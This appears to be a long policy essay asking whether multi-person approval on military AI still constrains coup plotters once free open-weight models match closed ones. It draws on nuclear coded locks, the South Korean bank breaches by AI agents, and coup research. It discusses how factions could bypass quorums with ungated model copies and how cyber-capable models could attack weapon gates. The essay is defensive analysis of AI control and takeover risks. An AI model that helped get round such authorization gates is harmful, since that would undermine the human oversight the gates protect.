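Running a cheap open model many times can make up for part of a closed model's lead. AISI estimates that a full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If a model succeeds once in eight attempts and each attempt is independent, ten attempts succeed at least once about 74% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that cannot attack a particular program may fail every time. Repeated attempts also help only if the user can fail safely. A plotter can try a thousand times against a copy of Firefox on a laptop, but perhaps only once against a military network that records every failed login.

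Interconnects describes the commercial version of this pattern, in which the cost of a task falls sharply once an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A quorum on the closed model is therefore a weaker check on established uses, which an open model may already handle, than on new ones.

### How long the quorum lasts

Suppose that in month 0 a closed model becomes able to read all the messages sent in a large city and identify the people organising opposition to the government. An armed force requires three of five officials to approve this use. No freely available model can do it, so a faction that cannot get the approvals would need thousands of trustworthy people to read the messages.

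Free models reach the same threshold in month 3 or month 7. From then on, a faction that has the messages and enough computers can run the search without a quorum, which only the official system still requires.

Legislators may have anticipated this. In month 0 they start work on a lasting defence, a law requiring telephone companies to encrypt messages so that the companies cannot hand them over. Passing the law and changing the equipment takes 12 months. The table shows how long the city is without protection.

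| Free copies arrive | Quorum restricts the ability for | Neither quorum nor new defence for |
|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | 3 months | 9 months |
| Month 7 | 7 months | 5 months |
| Month 12 | 12 months | None |

Starting earlier helps as much as lengthening the lag. If the developer warned the legislators five months before its model crossed the threshold, they would finish in month 7. With a seven-month lag, the defence would be ready exactly when the free copies arrived, and with a three-month lag the gap would shrink from nine months to four.

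Hardware requirements give the legislators a little more time. The first free model to cross the threshold may need an expensive server, and models that fit on a home computer take longer to catch up. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from up to a year earlier. A junior officer with a gaming computer might therefore have to wait until about month 12, by which time the new law would be in force, but a general with the budget for a server would not have to wait that long.

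Whether the lag is three months or seven, a quorum stops restricting an ability once a freely available model has it, for as long as anyone keeps a copy of that model. In the long run, the quorum restricts only the abilities that closed models have gained in the past few months. That could still be valuable if the newest abilities are the most dangerous, as Forethought expects, and if someone uses the delay to prepare.

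There is some evidence that people do use the delay. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders who received Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before comparable models became public. Finding a flaw is only the first step toward repairing it, but a necessary one. Uren (2026) argued in June that advances in open-weight models had already made the debate over withholding Mythos moot. Uren seems right about withholding it indefinitely, but undervalues the months in which the defenders had a better model than the attackers.

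### Whom withholding delays

Governments could try to lengthen the lag by asking developers to withhold weights or publish them later. Whether this would help depends on who has to wait. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model of the decision. A laboratory has an AI system that is useful for both attack and defence, and chooses between four policies:

- keep the system behind controlled access;
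- give it to selected defenders first, then publish the weights at time *τ*;
- publish the weights immediately with safeguards;
- publish them immediately with almost none.

While the laboratory withholds the weights, other people look for substitutes. They might steal the weights, train their own model on the system's answers, buy access through an intermediary or download a foreign model. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, find a substitute at a constant rate *λ*_S, and that ordinary defenders find one at the rate *λ*_D. The probability that a group with rate *λ* has found one after *t* years is

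1 − *e*^(−*λt*)

and its average wait is 1/*λ* years. Commey's baseline sets *λ*_S at 0.95 a year and *λ*_D at 0.70. Adversaries then wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. After one year, 61% of adversaries would have a substitute but only 50% of defenders.

Immediate publication would have given everyone the system, so its benefit to each group after a year depends on the share that would otherwise still lack it, which is 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders. If the system is equally useful to both, publication adds more to the defenders' expected ability. Commey uses the term "access inversion" for the corresponding effect of restriction, which gives adversaries an advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

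The result does not imply that the laboratory should publish. Commey's model also includes opportunistic attackers, who have few resources and almost no way to find a substitute. Publication gives them nearly the full ability at once. The total value of a policy is

*W* = ∫ *e*^(−*ρt*) [*b*(*t*) − *H*(*t*)] d*t* − *I*

where *b* is the benefit to ordinary users, *H* is the expected harm, *ρ* discounts the future and *I* is a one-off loss, which for open weights reflects the fact that nobody can recall them. The harm grows disproportionately as attackers get further ahead of defenders. Commey ran the model on three sets of 2,048 combinations of its 13 inputs. Each of the four policies came out best for some combinations, and how often each did so depended heavily on the ranges that Commey chose for the inputs. The model is useful for working out what one would need to measure, and it gives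 no general verdict for or against open weights.

Two of its assumptions fit the evidence from 2026 poorly. The baseline waits are longer than a year, while most measured lags are well under a year. The model also treats the waits of adversaries and defenders as independent, although both can download a new Chinese model on the same day. Commey acknowledges that it leaves out such common shocks. If a comparable free model arrives in month 7, any advantage adversaries gain from restriction mostly ends then.

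A faction could belong to either group of attackers. A few junior officers without money or contacts resemble the opportunists, and a delay would keep the ability from them until it became freely available. A president's inner circle resembles the sophisticated adversaries, because it could use an intelligence service to steal weights or buy access. Release rules would therefore hinder the weakest factions most.

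### What a head start for defenders is worth

Zhipu tried giving GLM-5.3 to defenders first by sharing it with selected partners. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, and admitted that it would lose control of the model after publication. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason to delay weights. Zhipu said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but it can enforce their use only on its own servers.

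Commey's model gives a way to judge the two weeks. A head start succeeds if the selected defenders finish their work before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. If the defenders finish at a constant rate *μ*, and independently of the adversaries, the probability is

*μ* ÷ (*μ* + *λ*_S) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*_S)*τ*))

The fraction is the chance that the defenders finish before the adversaries find a substitute, and the rest of the expression is the chance that either event happens before publication. Commey's baseline of 0.95 for *λ*_S gives the following results.

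| Publication after | Defence takes 1 month on average | Defence takes 12 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 36% | 4% |
| 3 months | 89% | 20% |
| 7 months | 93% | 35% |
| Never | 93% | 51% |

A delay of two weeks is enough to repair some urgent flaws, but it is almost useless for a defence that requires new equipment or a new law. Three months would be enough for most quick repairs. For those slower defences, even permanent secrecy works only about half the time, because adversaries have other ways to get the ability.

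OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. This form of tiered access can last for as long as the company keeps the weights private, so it restricts a particular model for much longer than Zhipu's delay did. But it restricts the ability to exploit flaws only until someone else publishes a comparable model.

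### Which governments could lengthen the lag

The first capable developer to publish determines the shortest lag. By Raschka's figures, the best Chinese open-weight model was three months behind closed models and the best American one was six. An American ban on open-weight releases would have left the lag at three months, because anyone could still have downloaded Kimi, the Chinese model. The lag would have risen to about six months if China had stopped its developers from publishing. It could reach the 12 months that the example required only if both governments stopped releases and developers elsewhere either stayed behind or stopped publishing too.

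Neither government had done so by early December 2026. Axios reported in August that the US administration appeared to be considering rules for open models, but Amazon still published Ergo at the end of the year. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to it. The restrictions may slow Zhipu's work, but they do not stop anyone from downloading its weights. The House committees' first recommendation is to build an American alternative to Chinese open models, which suggests that their chairmen want competitive American open weights.

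The chairmen also want to penalize developers that copy American models. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect closed models' answers, which they could then use for training. If much of their progress comes from this copying, developers of closed models could lengthen the delay by detecting such accounts, without any rule on publication. It is unclear how much does, since a developer that can build a model as large as Kimi K3 has considerable skill of its own.

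Chinese policy has mostly favoured publication. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that the State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that state funds and subsidised computing help developers sustain heavy losses. It quotes researchers at a state academy who describe the strategy as using cheap exports to tie foreign users to Chinese technology. This may be changing. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. The committee's chairmen present this as a trap for foreign customers. Such a restriction might also lengthen the lag everywhere outside China, but only if it stopped developers from publishing the weights at all, since someone in China could otherwise send a copy abroad.

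Restriction could also move use to places that are harder to see. CAISI, AISI and private firms can now download a new open-weight model, test it and warn the public about what it can do. If the best models circulated only as leaked files or through private sellers, plotters might have a capability for months before any defender knew about it. Honest users might turn to the same sellers, which would make the plotters harder to identify.

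The loss of visibility may be smaller than it sounds, because a downloaded model on a private computer is already hard to detect. In a secret market, someone planning a coup would also have to contact a seller who might be an informer and trust a file the seller could have altered. Those risks would deter some of the small factions against which a delay works best. To keep their warning time, governments could require developers to submit even unpublished models for testing.

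## What a quorum still controls when anyone can run a model

Even if a free model can do everything the government's own model can, its plans have no effect until people or machines carry them out. Premise 4 of the argument is that a gate protects only if access to the model is restricted. Whether that is true depends on where the armed force has put the gate. An officer can get around a gate on the official model by downloading a different one, but the download won't include the code or signatures that a gate on an effector requires.

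An armed force could mistakenly believe that requiring several people to authorize its AI model's commands also secures its weapons. Suppose the official AI system checks for three signatures before it commands a group of drones, but the drones accept commands from any program that can log in to their network. An officer with a login could connect a downloaded model that sends commands without checking for signatures. If the drones' own controllers check the signatures, the requirement applies whichever model sends the command.

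### The coded locks on nuclear weapons

Since the 1960s, the United States has controlled the use of its nuclear weapons by fitting the weapons themselves with coded locks, called permissive action links. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy decided to buy these locks for all the nuclear weapons placed with NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, compared five programmes in an attached memo. The smallest covered Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the largest, which Wiesner expected to cost about $23 million and to finish by August 1964.

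Wiesner listed four purposes that a lock might serve, in order of difficulty:

- stopping a single mentally disturbed person from using a weapon;
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
- stopping American or allied forces from using weapons without authority in a crisis or a battle;
- making a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it.

A military faction would come under the last two. Wiesner thought the available locks would certainly deter a unit from unauthorised use in a crisis, but he did not think they could fully protect a weapon that a group had seized. That would require a mechanism that destroyed the weapon if someone tried to bypass the lock.

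A lock restrains the people who have the weapon only if somebody else has the number. Wiesner also saw that any level of command could hold the number, including the American officer guarding the weapon in the field. If that officer had it, Wiesner wrote, readiness and control would return to what they had been before the lock.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, describes the system that developed from this programme. Permissive action links block the circuits that prepare a weapon for detonation until someone enters a code. A separate system requires a code to launch intercontinental missiles. Some warheads can detect tampering and disable themselves, which is close to what Wiesner wanted. But the manual says only that permissive action links delay a deliberate unauthorised act. Guards have to act during that delay. The security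 standard in the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters requires guards to regain control of a weapon immediately if they fail to keep intruders away from it.

With these locks, the weapon will not arm without the number, whether a general or a language model drafted the launch order. The handbook also describes a separate switch, meant to prevent accidents, that opens only on a signal of human intent. The weapon cannot store that signal and a human has to enter it, so onboard software could not supply it.

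A permissive action link is not a quorum, because one person may have the authority to order the release of its code. Wellerstein (2020), a historian of nuclear weapons, points out that practically every nuclear-armed state leaves the decision to its head of state alone. A government could turn the lock into a quorum by splitting the code among several officials with Shamir's method. NATO's procedure for allied crews already comes close to requiring two approvals. According to the Department of Defense's 1996 manual, NATO commanders authorise the allied unit's mission, and American commanders authorise the American guards to hand over the weapon. The guards hand it over only after valid orders have arrived through both channels.

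Locks also protect less once someone has opened them. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, American nuclear controls focus on preventing unauthorised use before the President has authorised any, so the danger of an unauthorised launch is greater after a first limited strike. Drones would raise the same problem. If three officers released fifty drones for one mission with no time limit, the commander would still have fifty working drones the next day.

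Nuclear weapons are also much easier to lock than drones. A country has relatively few of them, guards them closely, and does not expect plotters to be able to buy an unlocked one. A unit may keep hundreds of drones in a shed for months, maintained by its own technicians, and could buy unlocked replacements. Nuclear locks are good evidence that a lock can work regardless of who or what drafts the order, but weak evidence that a lock on drones would be as hard to get past.

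### What a downloaded model can do alone

An ungated copy helps a faction far more with some military functions than with others. The table lists what else the user would need for each function, assuming the model is good enough for the task.

| Function | What an ungated copy supplies | What the user still needs | What a quorum on the official model alone restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Options, timetables and draft orders | Current information about people, vehicles and supplies | Very little |
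| Intelligence analysis | Translation, summaries and searches | The intercepts, images or files, and a lot of computing for bulk work | Very little if the user already has the data, more if only the official model can reach it |
| Persuasion | Speeches, messages and legal arguments | A channel that the audience sees and trusts | Very little |
| Cyber operations | Help in finding and exploiting flaws | A route to the target, and a defender who has not repaired the flaws | The abilities that closed models have gained in recent months |
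| Steering drones | Software that plans routes or coordinates a group | The drones, a link to them and, for military ones, usually credentials | Very little if the unit can install its own software |
| Weapon release | An order in the right format | The release code, or a weapon without a lock | Nothing, unless the weapon obeys only the official model |

An ungated copy of a model comes closer to being enough for planning a coup than for any other part of it. But officers could always plan one with maps and a few trusted colleagues, without anyone's approval. The model replaces some of those colleagues, any of whom might have revealed the plot. If the official model were the only one that could plan better than top human experts, as Forethought fears, a quorum on it would restrict access to planning that officers could not do themselves.

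For intelligence analysis, the data matter more than the model. If the official model were the only practical way to search the 200 or so live sources that US European Command uses, requiring a quorum to use that model would restrict the search. But an officer who could copy the records onto a private machine could search them with any competent model. The quorum requirement therefore has to cover bulk access to the records, including copying them.

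How persuasive a message is depends on the channel that carries it. Forethought points out that coups often succeed by making success look inevitable, so that potential opponents stay at home. In one of its scenarios, most of an army's personnel take strategic advice from the same AI system, and a few officers break into it and use it to tell everyone that the coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. A downloaded model could easily write that message, and a plotter could post it on social media, but sending it through a system that soldiers trust would take credentials or a break-in.

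Multi-person authorization also protects only the weapons that require it. Forethought describes a group that uses AI to design and manufacture its own force in secret, without workers who might report it. Such a group would not need a release code, but it would need factories, robots and AI that could do most of the research and production, so an open-weight model alone would not be enough. Forethought recommends government oversight of AI-enabled weapons development to guard against this, since no quorum inside the armed forces would apply.

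### An illustration with three of five officers

Suppose an armed force requires any three of five officers to approve each use of its official model and each weapon release. A colonel who wants to use armed drones against the government would have to plan the operation and then release the drones.

For each step, the colonel will choose the route that needs the fewest approvals. If the same five officers control both gates, three who are willing to approve one step can approve the other, so the number of officers the colonel needs is set by the harder step:

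officers needed = the larger of (fewest approvals for planning, fewest approvals for release)

If separate panels of five control the two gates, the colonel needs the sum of the two numbers. The table assumes the plan is too complicated to make without AI.

| Model available | Drones | Approvals for planning | Approvals for release | Officers needed, same panel | Officers needed, separate panels |
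|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official only | Locked | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Ungated copy | Locked | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Official only | Unlocked | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ungated copy | Unlocked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ungated copy cuts the approvals needed for planning from three to none, but the whole plan still needs three as long as the drones are locked. It needs none only if every step can be done without approval, as when the colonel's unit already controls armed drones that have no release codes. In that case, the official model's approval requirement was the only one the colonel faced, and downloading the ungated copy avoids it.

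If separate panels approve planning and drone release, an ungated copy of the model halves the number of officers the colonel has to win over. If a single panel approves both, the number stays the same, but the officers lose a warning. Previously they would have seen a suspicious planning request, perhaps weeks in advance, and one loyal officer could have reported it. Now they may not hear of the operation until they receive an urgent request to release the drones.

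The copy could also make it easier to get the three signatures. Suppose each officer has a probability *p* of approving an unlawful request, independently of the others. The probability that at least three of the five approve is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

If *p* is 10%, the colonel succeeds 0.9% of the time. If a model helps the colonel write a convincing false justification and *p* rises to 30%, the colonel succeeds 16% of the time. The colonel still needs three approvals but is about 19 times as likely to get them. These figures assume that the officers decide independently. One forged report might convince all five, so the colonel's real chance could be higher. The officers need their own source of information because the colonel's request is poor evidence of what is happening.

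Real plans have more than two steps, and plotters can replace a locked step with an unlocked one. If the drones are locked, the colonel might look for armoured vehicles that need only a driver and fuel. A good planning model would help with that search. The military could do the same search first by listing what each commander could use tomorrow without anyone else's approval. If the list includes enough force to take the capital, locking the drones will not achieve much.

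### Models that can attack the gate

The main exception is a model that is strong in cyber offence. A gate on an effector is mostly software, and software has flaws. A model that could find and exploit them might let a faction release the drones without any signatures, or prevent the lawful commanders from using theirs.

Forethought described such a scenario in 2025. A government centralises AI development, and the President and a few senior officials keep the most advanced cyber abilities to themselves. AI-controlled robots replace more and more soldiers. When the legislature opposes the President, the President hacks many military AI systems at once, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law.

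The scenario works only if the armed forces have deployed many fully autonomous weapons, because hacking a system that cannot act without a crew would not provide troops. The attackers must also have far better cyber abilities than everyone else, or they could not take over enough systems before the defenders responded. Forethought adds that many of the weapons might share the same flaws if one developer's AI had designed most of them in a hurry.

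A freely available model cannot provide the exclusive abilities the scenario requires, because defenders can download it too and can usually get a closed model that is several months ahead. The scenario is therefore a stronger argument for requiring a quorum for the newest closed cyber models than a warning about open weights. A freely available model is still dangerous to a gate with unrepaired flaws.

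### The South Korean bank breaches

The breaches of South Korean financial firms in autumn 2026 are useful evidence of what an attacker can do to real institutions with widely available models. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) describes the breaches, which came to light on 30 September, as the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. The early count was at least seven firms and 68,000 people. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reports that regulators had counted 16 firms and about 100,000 exposed records by 14 October.

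The American security firm CrowdStrike found files on the attacker's servers showing that the attacker ran ARTEX, a Chinese open-source tool, on a DeepSeek model and used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 for additional work, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). CrowdStrike had moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money, but nobody had confirmed the attacker's identity.

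The most worrying part of the attacks on South Korean banks is their speed. In *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026), Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, says human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that people without specialised skills could now use AI to hack easily. AI could also help a small military faction, which would otherwise have to recruit a team of hackers and trust them all.

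But the attacker did not get very far into the banks. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, attributes the limited damage to the attacker's route through supporting networks, which had weaker security than the banks' core systems. CrowdStrike's two examples, a loan inquiry service for brokers and a mobile system for employees, fit that account. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, but KB Kookmin reported 119 and Hana 89. Two other banks detected attempts and confirmed no leaks. Park reports that regulators had found no evidence that the attacker took account or card numbers. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) cites a contrary report from the security news site BleepingComputer that the attacks exposed card information.

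The case is also weaker evidence about ungated copies than it looks, because the attacker probably reached the DeepSeek model through a reseller, according to the CrowdStrike findings that Bot Mutiny quotes. If so, someone else was running the main model and could in principle have kept logs or refused service. The attacker might have done just as well with a private copy, but seems not to have needed one.

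A well-designed gate on weapons should be more like a bank's core systems than its loan inquiry service, so the breaches do not show that free models can open such a gate. Hwang warned, however, that they might have been a test before larger attacks. The breaches also suggest that an armed force should worry about its supporting networks, which handle pay, supplies, maintenance and messages. A faction that altered messages or supply records could mislead the approving officers or keep loyal units from moving, even if all the weapon locks still worked.

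Unlike the bank attacker, some plotters inside an armed force would already have accounts on the networks that the gate depends on, and might know which systems were old or badly maintained. But an officer caught attacking a military network would probably face arrest, and the investigation might uncover the rest of the plot.

### Repairing the gate before an attack

The usual reply is that the same models help defenders, who can find and fix flaws in their own systems before anyone attacks. Forethought recommends using powerful cyber AI this way to protect AI developers, governments and essential infrastructure before deploying it widely, with several people monitoring its use. Lim likewise told Lee that defenders need to find weaknesses before attackers do and build systems that can respond automatically at any hour. After the breaches, South Korean banks began using AI tools to test their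 defences (Park, 2026, *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*).

Defenders have advantages over attackers. They can give a model the gate's source code and design documents, let it search for flaws for months, and shut the system down for repairs. A gate that only checks signatures can also be a fairly small program, which makes it easier to examine thoroughly than a bank's entire software. If defenders also have a better closed model, they should find most of the flaws that an open-weight model could find later.

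However, finding flaws is often easier than fixing them. South Korean regulators inspected 555 financial firms and found deficiencies at 130 of them (23%). Park lists missing security updates among the common problems, along with poor oversight of systems that their makers no longer supported and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring. Where updates were missing, someone had already found the flaw and published a repair that the firm had not installed, so a better model for finding flaws would not have helped. The inspections do not establish that the attacker used these weaknesses, but they make it hard to assume that institutions will repair the flaws they know about. Armed forces may be even slower, because they have to test a change to a weapon before they can rely on it in combat.

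AI defences can also conflict with isolation. According to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026), South Korean authorities were considering whether to relax the rules that keep banks' internal networks separate, so that banks could use more AI in their defences. A connection that lets a bank use an outside model might also give an attacker a way in. Open weights can avoid this problem, because an armed force can copy a downloaded model onto an isolated network and use it to look for flaws there without connecting the network to anything. Open-weight models may therefore be as useful to the defenders of an authorization gate as to its attackers.

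On balance, the cyber exception makes a gate on effectors less reliable but not pointless. To get past it, a faction would have to find a flaw that the defenders had missed or neglected and exploit it without raising an alarm, which is much harder than drafting a plan on a laptop. How much harder depends on how well the armed force maintains the gate, and outsiders can't easily judge that.

### Where to require approval

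A quorum on the model alone is still useful for some purposes, most clearly for controlling access to the newest closed models for cyber offence while no open-weight model can match them. Those closed models are also the greatest threat to the gates on weapons, so restricting them gives defenders time to fix weaknesses in the gates. The quorum would have to bind senior officials as well as junior officers, because the President in Forethought's scenario already had access.

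A quorum can also restrict work that depends on the government's own machines or data. Running thousands of agents at once takes a data centre, and the people who run it can refuse to start the job without the required signatures. A faction could avoid this restriction if it could rent similar capacity elsewhere. Access controls on the sensitive databases themselves would protect them from every model, including the official one.

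Requiring a quorum to use a model for planning, drafting and persuasive writing achieves little once free models are good enough at these tasks. It would probably also push more officers towards unregistered copies, so an armed force would do better to require a quorum only for actions.

Weapon release clearly needs multi-person approval enforced by the effector, the system that carries out the action. The same is true of control of large groups of armed drones, the accounts and equipment used for offensive cyber operations, bulk access to personal data, and messages to the whole force. In each case, the effector should check the signatures itself and refuse any unsigned command, even one from the official AI.

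The nuclear experience suggests some of the details. The approvers should keep their keys away from the unit that has the weapons, or the lock will add little control, as Wiesner saw. At least some approvers should come from outside the commander's chain of command, as in the NATO procedure. A weapon that detects tampering should disable itself, and someone must be ready to respond during the delay the lock provides. Each approval should expire, and should specify the mission, the area and the number of weapons.

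Requiring a quorum's approval would slow an armed force down, sometimes dangerously. A quorum could not meet in time to approve each shot at an incoming missile, so the approvers could authorise an air-defence system in advance to fire at missiles and aircraft within a certain area, and require new signatures before it could attack anything on the ground. For drones in a fast-moving battle, they might authorise a mission lasting several hours. Looser approvals let commanders act faster but also let a disloyal commander do more without new signatures, so each force would have to decide how much delay it could accept for each type of weapon.

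No quorum will control shop-bought drones or ordinary internet connections, so an armed force has to rely on detecting and stopping attacks that use them.

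## Whether free access strengthens a faction or its opponents

A faction that obtains an AI model it can use without multi-person authorization still needs other people in the armed forces to help it, or at least not to stop it. Premise 5 of the argument is that having such a model leaves the faction better off. Whether it does depends on how coups succeed and on what the faction's opponents can do with the same freely available models.

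### Coups as contests over expectations

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh compares three ways of understanding a military coup. If a coup is like a battle, the side with more force and better tactics should win, and if it is like an election, the side that more officers prefer should win. Singh thinks it is closer to a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Officers don't want to fight soldiers from their own country or end up on the losing side, so they back the side they expect most other officers to back.

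Singh used a database of coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and hundreds of hours of interviews about seven attempts in Ghana. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), most of the officers he interviewed said their own politics had little to do with which side they took. The one detailed case outside Ghana in Singh's book is the Soviet coup of August 1991. The plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, but Yeltsin convinced the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters began to doubt that their troops would obey, cancelled an attack on the parliament and soon gave up.

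A simple inequality captures the idea. Suppose an officer prefers the government, so that joining the plotters has a cost *g* in conscience, and that ending up on the losing side has a cost *c*. If the officer thinks the plotters will win with probability *p*, backing the government has an expected cost of *pc*, and backing the plotters has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c* + *g*. The officer does better by backing the plotters only if

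*p* > ½ + *g* ÷ 2*c*

An officer with no preference switches sides when *p* passes 50%. If *g* is 40% of *c*, the officer switches at 70%, and if *g* is as large as *c*, the officer never switches. In these terms, Singh's view is that *g* is usually small compared with *c*. This is also why a minority of an army can carry out a coup. Tom Davidson, one of the three researchers behind Forethought's proposals, told Filan in the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that the majority may prefer the old government but fail to defend it because its members don't know how many of their colleagues agree.

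Several failed coups suggest that *g* can be large. Orbach, a historian, points to the July 1944 plot against Hitler. The plotters told other officers that the whole army was with them, but both sides believed that soldiers would not follow anyone against Hitler while he was alive. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers were starting to lean towards the rebels until the emperor, whom they regarded as divine, ordered the army to put the revolt down. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* raises a similar doubt about one of Singh's own cases. Singh thinks plotters in Ghana in 1967 nearly won by controlling the message, but officers loyal to the government arrested them anyway.

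Controlling what the public hears has also become harder. In July 2016, Turkish plotters seized a major newspaper, the state broadcaster and CNN Türk. President Erdoğan still reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks. Orbach concludes that neither side in a modern country can count on silencing the other.

The historical evidence comes mostly from countries where coups are common. According to Singh, cited in Good Authority, 80% of sub-Saharan African countries had at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2000. *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (Singh, 2022) attributes the nine attempts within twelve months in 2021 and 2022 to coincidence among countries already prone to coups. The record is therefore a better guide to how an attempt succeeds once it has begun than to how likely one is in a stable democracy.

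### Rival forces as a check

Many rulers protect themselves with a presidential guard or militarised police outside the army's command, a practice political scientists call counterbalancing. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, used sixteen case studies and data on states' security forces to show that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had such forces. This was mainly because counterbalancing gave some soldiers an incentive to resist, and less because it made it harder for plotters to coordinate different forces.

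If rival forces protected a ruler mainly by blocking coordination among plotters, a model that helped the plotters coordinate could undo much of that protection. A model has less effect on a guard whose members would lose their jobs and status under a new ruler. The same reasoning supports choosing some of a quorum's approvers from a separate force, because those officers would have their own reasons to refuse a general's unlawful request.

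Counterbalancing also has drawbacks. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), De Bruin explains that it can create resentment in the army that provokes new coup attempts, and that it makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. It also doesn't protect against the ruler, since a guard loyal to the president can help the president close the parliament.

### What a model can supply

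A language model can do staff work, write messages and draft legal arguments. Coups rarely lacked staff work, since armies are full of people trained to do it, but a model lets plotters do it without telling those people about the plot.

Messages are more central to Singh's theory, because a convincing one changes officers' estimates of *p*. Davidson described to Filan a University of Zurich experiment in which an AI posted arguments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI researched each person's background and wrote emotional stories tailored to it. Davidson recalled that it ranked among the most persuasive few percent of commenters. This is good evidence that a model can win over a stranger in an online argument, but an officer during a coup wants to know what the Third Brigade is doing, and a well-written message only helps if the officer trusts the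 sender.

Free models could even make broadcasts less useful to plotters. Once officers know that anyone can produce a convincing video of the chief of staff, they have reason to ignore such videos and telephone people they know. This would favour commanders with wide personal contacts, on either side. Confusion could still help plotters who already had troops in the capital, because they would only need most other units to stay in their barracks. Both effects are conjecture, and which would be larger probably depends on whether the armed force has a trusted way to confirm orders.

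Legal argument is most useful to someone who already holds office. Davidson told Filan that the US Constitution is clearly intended to limit the president's control over the military, but that he could not be confident its text would forbid a robot army that simply obeyed the president. A model could write a long and persuasive memorandum arguing that the text permits such an army. The president's opponents could use the same model to write a reply, and judges would still decide which was right, unless the president ignored them.

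No model can issue an order with the authority of the Japanese emperor, and downloading one does not give a captain more soldiers. In the inequality, a model can change *p* and perhaps reduce *g* by supplying excuses. It cannot directly change *c*, because only people with force can punish whoever backs the wrong side.

### A junior unit, senior officers and a head of state

The value of an ungated copy depends on what its user already has.

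| User | What the user already has | What an ungated copy adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior unit | Some soldiers and their weapons | Planning and technical help that a quorum would have refused | Rank, contacts and other units' obedience |
| Conspiracy of senior officers | Staff, official systems and command of many units | Help that leaves no trace in official logs | Confidence that subordinates will obey |
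| Head of state | Legal command and the power to replace officials | Little, unless the official system refuses or exposes the request | Cooperation from soldiers, courts and civil servants |

The copy of the model makes the most difference to the junior unit, because five senior officials would almost certainly have refused its request. But junior officers have poor prospects of carrying out a successful coup to begin with. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) covers 477 military coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 229 succeeded. The leaders of 286 attempts came from outside the political elite, mostly from the middle and lower ranks. Attempts by officers at the top of the hierarchy were much more likely to succeed.

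This could be because senior officers plan better, in which case a good model would narrow the difference. The Tokyo revolt suggests that authority also matters. Its leaders, mostly lieutenants and captains, commanded more than a thousand soldiers and had occupied much of the city centre, yet Orbach describes them as almost paralysed whenever they met a senior officer. Better planning would not have given them authority over a general. Junior officers do sometimes succeed, as in Egypt in 1952. Albrecht and colleagues count that coup, which Colonel Nasser led, as one by outsiders, although a general took part.

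Senior conspirators gain less skill from a free model, since they have trained staff and may have access to better models. They mainly gain secrecy, because a general with a private copy can plan without trusting staff officers or leaving a record in the official system. Three senior conspirators might also be three of the five approvers. The quorum would then not stop them, and they would need the copy only to hide their preparations. The Soviet plotters of 1991 had the support of the high command but failed because they did not trust their troops to obey. A model could have helped them write a better broadcast, but Yeltsin's side could have used one too.

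In a self-coup, a head of state takes power illegally while in office. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, about two a year. The count excludes leaders who removed limits on their power gradually. Davidson gives Venezuela as the clearest example of this gradual process, because its leaders filled the courts and legislature with supporters over many years.

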